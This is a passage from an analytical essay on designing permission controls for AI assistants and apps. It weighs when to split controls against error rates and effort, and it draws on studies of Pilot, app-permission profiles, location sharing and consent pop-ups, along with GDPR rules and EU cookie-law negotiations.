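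A system that takes requests in words can show its interpretation and let the person correct it, but how much this helps depends on how many mistakes people catch. In the two-permission example, if the system misreads each permission a quarter of the time, regardless of what that permission is worth to the user, and users correct nothing, the result is worth 1.25 on average. The single switch would give them 1.5. If users catch a third of the mistakes, the two are equal. If they catch all of them, the result is worth 2, minus the effort of checking.

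Pilot offers some evidence about whether people catch mistakes. It showed users the rules it had made from a request and applied them only if users accepted them, so the participant who had asked for academic papers could see that the system had merely picked out the word "academic".

Showing participants their rules wasn't enough by itself to increase trust. Of the ten participants, eight trusted the system's interpretation in the version with only buttons, six in the version that listed their rules, and nine in the version that also showed what the rules were doing. The sample is tiny, but participants' comments support the same conclusion. One was about to add more filters when they noticed that an existing one matched nothing.

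Most participants found problems by reading the feed rather than checking the rules. They didn't want an explanation on every post, though they liked summaries, such as the share of posts their rules were hiding. Three saw a mistake and knew how to fix it but decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

Readers can scroll past an unwanted post in a feed, but they are less likely to notice that a rule has wrongly removed one, so Pilot required a closer match to exclude a post than to include it. With permissions, people are more likely to miss access that the system should not have had. A wrongly refused permission usually makes a task fail, while an assistant that reads private messages may leave no sign of it in its answer. Correcting the assistant's interpretation afterwards doesn't undo the reading, so the user needs to see that interpretation before the assistant gets access.

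The interpretation a system displays must also be the one it acts on. In Pilot, a language model proposed rules, but a fixed procedure applied them, so deleting a rule reliably removed its effect. Deletion is not reliable in this way when an assistant keeps its notes about a user as text for a model to read. The user may delete "likes having messages summarised" and find that the assistant still summarises them because of something else in its notes. Goyal and colleagues propose testing whether edits to a system's visible memory change what it does later.

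Even correct interpretations go out of date. Goyal and colleagues use the term *preference debt* for the work of cleaning up stored rules that no longer match what a person wants. One participant expected their own quick reactions to spoil the feed and planned to repair it every couple of days. Seven of the ten participants said they would open their preference list only every week or two, so a wrong rule could stay active that long before they saw it.

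## Which decisions deserve a separate control?

An assistant that asks good questions still needs some settings, if only to determine what it may do before it has asked anything. Its designer has to decide which settings to split. A split lowers the expressiveness loss, the value people miss because the interface can't state the policy they want. But it also takes effort and may lead to more reporting errors. A simple rule weighs these three costs:

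Split a control if: value recovered > added loss from errors + added effort

This rule is an original model that nobody has tested on real users. Splitting a control helps only people who want different answers to the questions it combines.

### The two-permission example with all three costs

In the earlier example, where calendar and message access are each worth +2 or −1, a single switch that people set wrongly with probability *e* is worth 1.5 − 2*e* on average. Two separate switches, each set wrongly with probability *f*, are worth 2 − 3*f*. Let *c* be the extra effort of the second switch, measured in the same units. Splitting pays when:

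2 − 3*f* − *c* > 1.5 − 2*e*, which means *f* < (0.5 + 2*e* − *c*)/3

If *e* is 5% and the second switch takes no effort, splitting the control leaves people worse off only when *f* exceeds 20%, which means four times as many mistakes per switch. If the second switch does take effort, the limit is lower.

| Extra effort (*c*) | Splitting pays if *f* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 15% |
| 0.30 | 10% |
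| 0.45 | 5% |

An effort of 0.3 is almost a third as bad as having an unwanted permission. It is that high because it includes finding the page and working out what "messages" covers, as well as the tap itself.

People set a switch once and benefit for as long as they leave it set. If the values in the example are monthly and people have a 5% error rate with either design, separate switches gain them 0.45 a month, which makes up for an initial effort of 0.9 in two months. A runtime prompt takes effort every time it appears, so a distinction may be worth a standing rule but not a prompt.

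Splitting is harder to justify when few people want different answers for the two permissions. If half of all users still welcome each permission but only one in ten wants just one of them, the single switch is worth 1.9 − 2.8*e*. With *e* at 5%, splitting is worse than the single switch once *f* exceeds 8%, even if splitting takes no effort. If nearly everyone wanted calendar help and almost no one wanted their messages read, one switch that granted only calendar access would be enough.

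### Permanent and reversible actions

The rule gives different answers for trivial and serious actions, even when the same share of people want them separated. For example, a coding agent might have one switch that lets it both edit and delete files. Every user values the editing at +10. Letting the agent delete files without asking is worth +1 to nine users in ten, because it saves time. To the tenth, it is worth −1 if they can restore deleted files and −100 if they can't. Users set any switch wrongly 5% of the time.

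| Average per user | Files can be restored | Deletion is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Value recovered by a separate deletion switch | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Added loss from errors | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Most effort that the split can justify | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The tenth user puts up with the deletions to keep the editing when files can be restored, but turns the switch off and loses the editing too when deletion is permanent. If the second switch takes effort equivalent to 0.3 per user, it is worth adding only when deletion is permanent.

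This calculation assumes that the tenth user thinks about deletion before turning on the combined switch. If they don't, they end up at −90 instead of 10, and a separate switch that they set correctly would recover an average of 10 per user. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode combines these two permissions within the working directory, so a developer who thinks of it as a mode for edits could make this mistake. An agent could also list deletions in the plan it presents before starting, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands.

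### Defaults with exceptions

Many people will never touch the second switch, so the designer also has to choose its default. Suppose nobody changes it. If deletion is off, the nine in ten users who want it on lose 1 each, an average of 0.9 across all users. If it is on, the tenth user loses 100 when deletion is permanent, an average of 10, but only 1 when they can restore the files, an average of 0.1. The better default is therefore off for permanent deletion and on for reversible deletion, even though nine in ten users want the permission in both cases.

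With a good default, only people who want something different have to change a setting. An agent might delete temporary files freely but ask before deleting anything it can't restore, and a user could add an exception for a particular folder. Many products put such exceptions behind a link to "advanced settings", which keeps the first page short.

Few people follow a link to more options. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that showed them privacy pop-ups as they browsed. Seven of the eight pop-up designs had such a link. In 1,280 recorded responses, people clicked it only 88 times, and 17 responses accepted a specific selection of purposes or companies.

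Not everyone was happy with the simple choices. When the researchers showed participants their answers, 11 disagreed that these matched their ideal settings. Some felt a pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on its second page. Most participants were young and university-educated, and the researchers expected them to understand such pop-ups better than the average person.

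In the two-permission example, a page of exceptions could recover up to 0.5 per user, but only up to 0.035 if 7% of the people who needed it opened it. Advanced settings suit people who care enough about something to look for it. They are a poor place for the only control over permanent deletion, because someone without a backup may not know to look for it.

### A few profiles for many users

Designers can also offer a few *profiles*, ready-made sets of answers that each suit a group of similar users. A profile bundles answers that people tend to choose together. In *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones*, Liu, Lin and Sadeh (2013) looked for such groups in the settings of 4.8 million users of LBE Privacy Guard, mainly in mainland China. This Android app let users allow or deny 12 permissions separately for each of their other apps, or choose to be prompted each time.

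Only about 3% of users changed any setting during the ten-day study. The researchers focused on about 239,000 users who had at least 20 apps and had chosen "deny" or "ask" at least once. These users had an average of 23 apps with about three permissions per app, so they each faced more than 60 decisions on average.

For the 100 most popular apps, at least 80% of users agreed on the setting in 63.9% of app-permission combinations. A single default would be enough in those cases, provided the minority didn't stand to lose much. The other 36% are better candidates for a separate control.

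The researchers then grouped users by how readily they granted each of the 12 permissions. With one profile for everybody, the average variance in users' preferences was 0.511. With five profiles, the variance within each group averaged 0.216, so people in the same group were much more alike. A sixth profile seemed to add little. Even three profiles predicted people's settings nearly as well as a fully personal model, and were easier to describe.

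They also tested a personal predictor, which used a user's decisions about a fifth of their apps to predict the rest with 87.8% accuracy. Asking the user about the 10% of decisions with the least certain predictions raised overall accuracy to 91.8%, assuming the user always answered correctly. For every 100 decisions, those ten questions removed about four mistakes, while ten chosen at random would have removed about one. A designer who can't ask about every decision separately can use predictions like these to choose which ones to ask about.

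These figures describe settings, which may contain mistakes, and the prediction tests left out everyone's "ask" choices. The app's users had modified their phones to gain this control, so they were probably more interested in permissions than most people. The study also can't show whether people would pick the right profile, because nobody in it chose one.

### Do profiles change what people want?

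Wilson and colleagues tested profiles with 33 students and university staff, who ran a location-sharing app on their phones for three weeks. One group started with a short wizard based on profiles, which asked which friends could always see their location and which could see it only when they were at work. The other group wrote their own rules about people, times and places. Both groups could then edit their rules in the same interface.

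Every evening, participants reviewed about 20 imaginary requests from their friends to see where they had been that day, and said whether they were satisfied with how their settings would have responded. The profile group's settings granted 51% of requests, compared with 36% in the other group. Yet the two groups were satisfied with almost the same share of outcomes, 81% and 82%.

The profiles fitted less well at first. Satisfaction in the profile group rose from 70% in the first week to 86% in the third, as people edited their settings. But the two groups still shared their locations differently after the edits. People who had started with profiles mostly added friends to existing rules, nearly always rules that shared their location everywhere and at all times. Those who had started with their own rules mostly wrote new ones for a few friends, with various limits on time and place.

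The profiles may have made it easier for people to share as much as they had always wanted to, or the starting point may have changed how much sharing felt normal. The researchers lean towards the second explanation. They measured willingness to share independently of the settings by combining the requests people were happy to grant with those they regretted refusing. Willingness was 67% in the profile group and 55% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence for the main difference in sharing is also fairly weak, because its *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

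The three-cost rule treats people's wishes as fixed, so it has a problem if starting profiles change those wishes. People could be equally satisfied with two menus that lead them to share very different amounts, and the rule couldn't be used to choose between the menus. A designer can at least avoid choosing a starting profile that permits a lot of sharing just to benefit the provider. An AI system that learns from the settings should also know which profile a person started with, because a permission they left in place is weaker evidence of what they want than one they added.

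### Who chooses the menu?

The rule counts only users' gains and losses, but the company that designs the menu has its own interests. In the two-permission example, separate switches would give the company access to the messages of 50% of users, while a single switch would give it access to the messages of 75%. If the company can use the messages to train models or sell advertising, it may prefer the single switch even though users are worse off.

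Bundling doesn't always increase access. If a welcome permission is worth +1 and an unwelcome one −2, only 25% of users turn the single switch on, and the provider would get more access by splitting it. A provider that wants as much data as possible will therefore bundle an unpopular permission with a feature people value highly, but separate the two when bundling would lead too many people to refuse both. Google's Gemini bundles an unpopular permission with a valued feature, since people who want help with their calendar must accept a setting that allows training, though this doesn't show why Google designed it this way.

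The pop-up experiment shows how much a website can raise acceptance through the options it puts on the first page. People were 9 to 20 percentage points less likely to accept everything when that page listed purposes or companies beside the buttons for accepting or rejecting everything. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page made them 22 to 23 points more likely to accept.

EU law limits this kind of bundling. Recital 43 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) presumes that consent is not freely given if people can't consent separately to different uses of their data, where separate consent would be appropriate. The same presumption applies if a service depends on consent to something it doesn't need. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in *Consent under GDPR* (2026). A photo-editing app asks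 for the user's location and for permission to track them for advertising. The app needs neither to edit photos, so it must still let people use it for that if they refuse both. The EDPB also considers a purpose such as "improving user experience" too vague for valid consent.

A company may sometimes charge people who refuse. The EDPB's opinion on such offers (2024) cites a ruling by the EU's top court that people who refuse particular uses of their data must get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A fee brings back some of the distortion. If refusing costs €5 a month, people who would pay only €3 to avoid tracking will accept it, and their "yes" will look the same as one from somebody who doesn't mind.

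The GDPR doesn't settle most questions about AI controls. The presumption matters only when a company relies on consent, which is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. The law also separates uses of data, so it offers little guidance on whether a coding agent needs different permissions for editing and deleting. Even where the law applies, someone has to judge when separate consent is "appropriate", and the three-cost rule could help with that judgment.

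EU lawmakers are trying to reduce the effort that all this consent requires. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the European Commission proposed fewer cookie banners, one-click answers, and preferences that people could save in their browser, so that one decision could replace hundreds. But in June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the browser signal that would have replaced the banners. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the decision followed intense industry lobbying in which Google played a central role.

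In October 2026, the Council agreed a negotiating position that would remove the need for consent in some cases, such as measuring a site's audience or keeping a device secure (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Websites would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The first change would save users effort by taking a decision away from them, whereas the waiting period would let them keep the decision without being worn down by repeated requests. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has a position, and it had none in late October.

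### More control without more questions

People often say they want more control than they have. Wu, Liu and colleagues showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with many new controls in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2026). Participants could set how much each of five kinds of data influenced their feed, mix in unfamiliar content, and save combinations of settings as modes. On average, they rated their control at 2.8 out of 5 for the recommendation systems they already used and 4.5 for the mock-up.

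The mock-up didn't change any real recommendations, so these ratings measure how much control people thought the settings would give them. Some said that knowing the controls existed would make them trust a platform more, even if they never used them. One found that having so many options made her think less about whether the company was selling her data. A provider could therefore earn trust by offering separate controls for many small decisions but not for the important one.

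Participants also worried about complexity. Seven suggested a basic version with advanced settings behind it, and six wanted the controls grouped into a few ready-made modes. Citing earlier studies, the researchers note that beyond some point extra options no longer make people feel more in control and may frustrate them. They think companies face a dilemma, since deciding for users treats them like children and leaving everything to them may overwhelm them.

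The dilemma is less severe if a designer lets people state many policies without making them answer as many questions. Defaults and profiles can cover most decisions for most people, and anyone who wants an exception can set one. The number of decisions that can be displayed prominently is still limited, because people rarely look past the first page. The three-cost rule suggests reserving that page for decisions on which many users differ or where a mistake would do serious harm.

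Providers have a weaker case for bundling choices to avoid overloading users when they make only one answer easy. A "reject all" button is as simple as an "accept all" button, but Nouwens and colleagues found that half of the consent pop-ups they examined on 680 popular UK websites had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% had one that took no more clicks to reach than "accept all".
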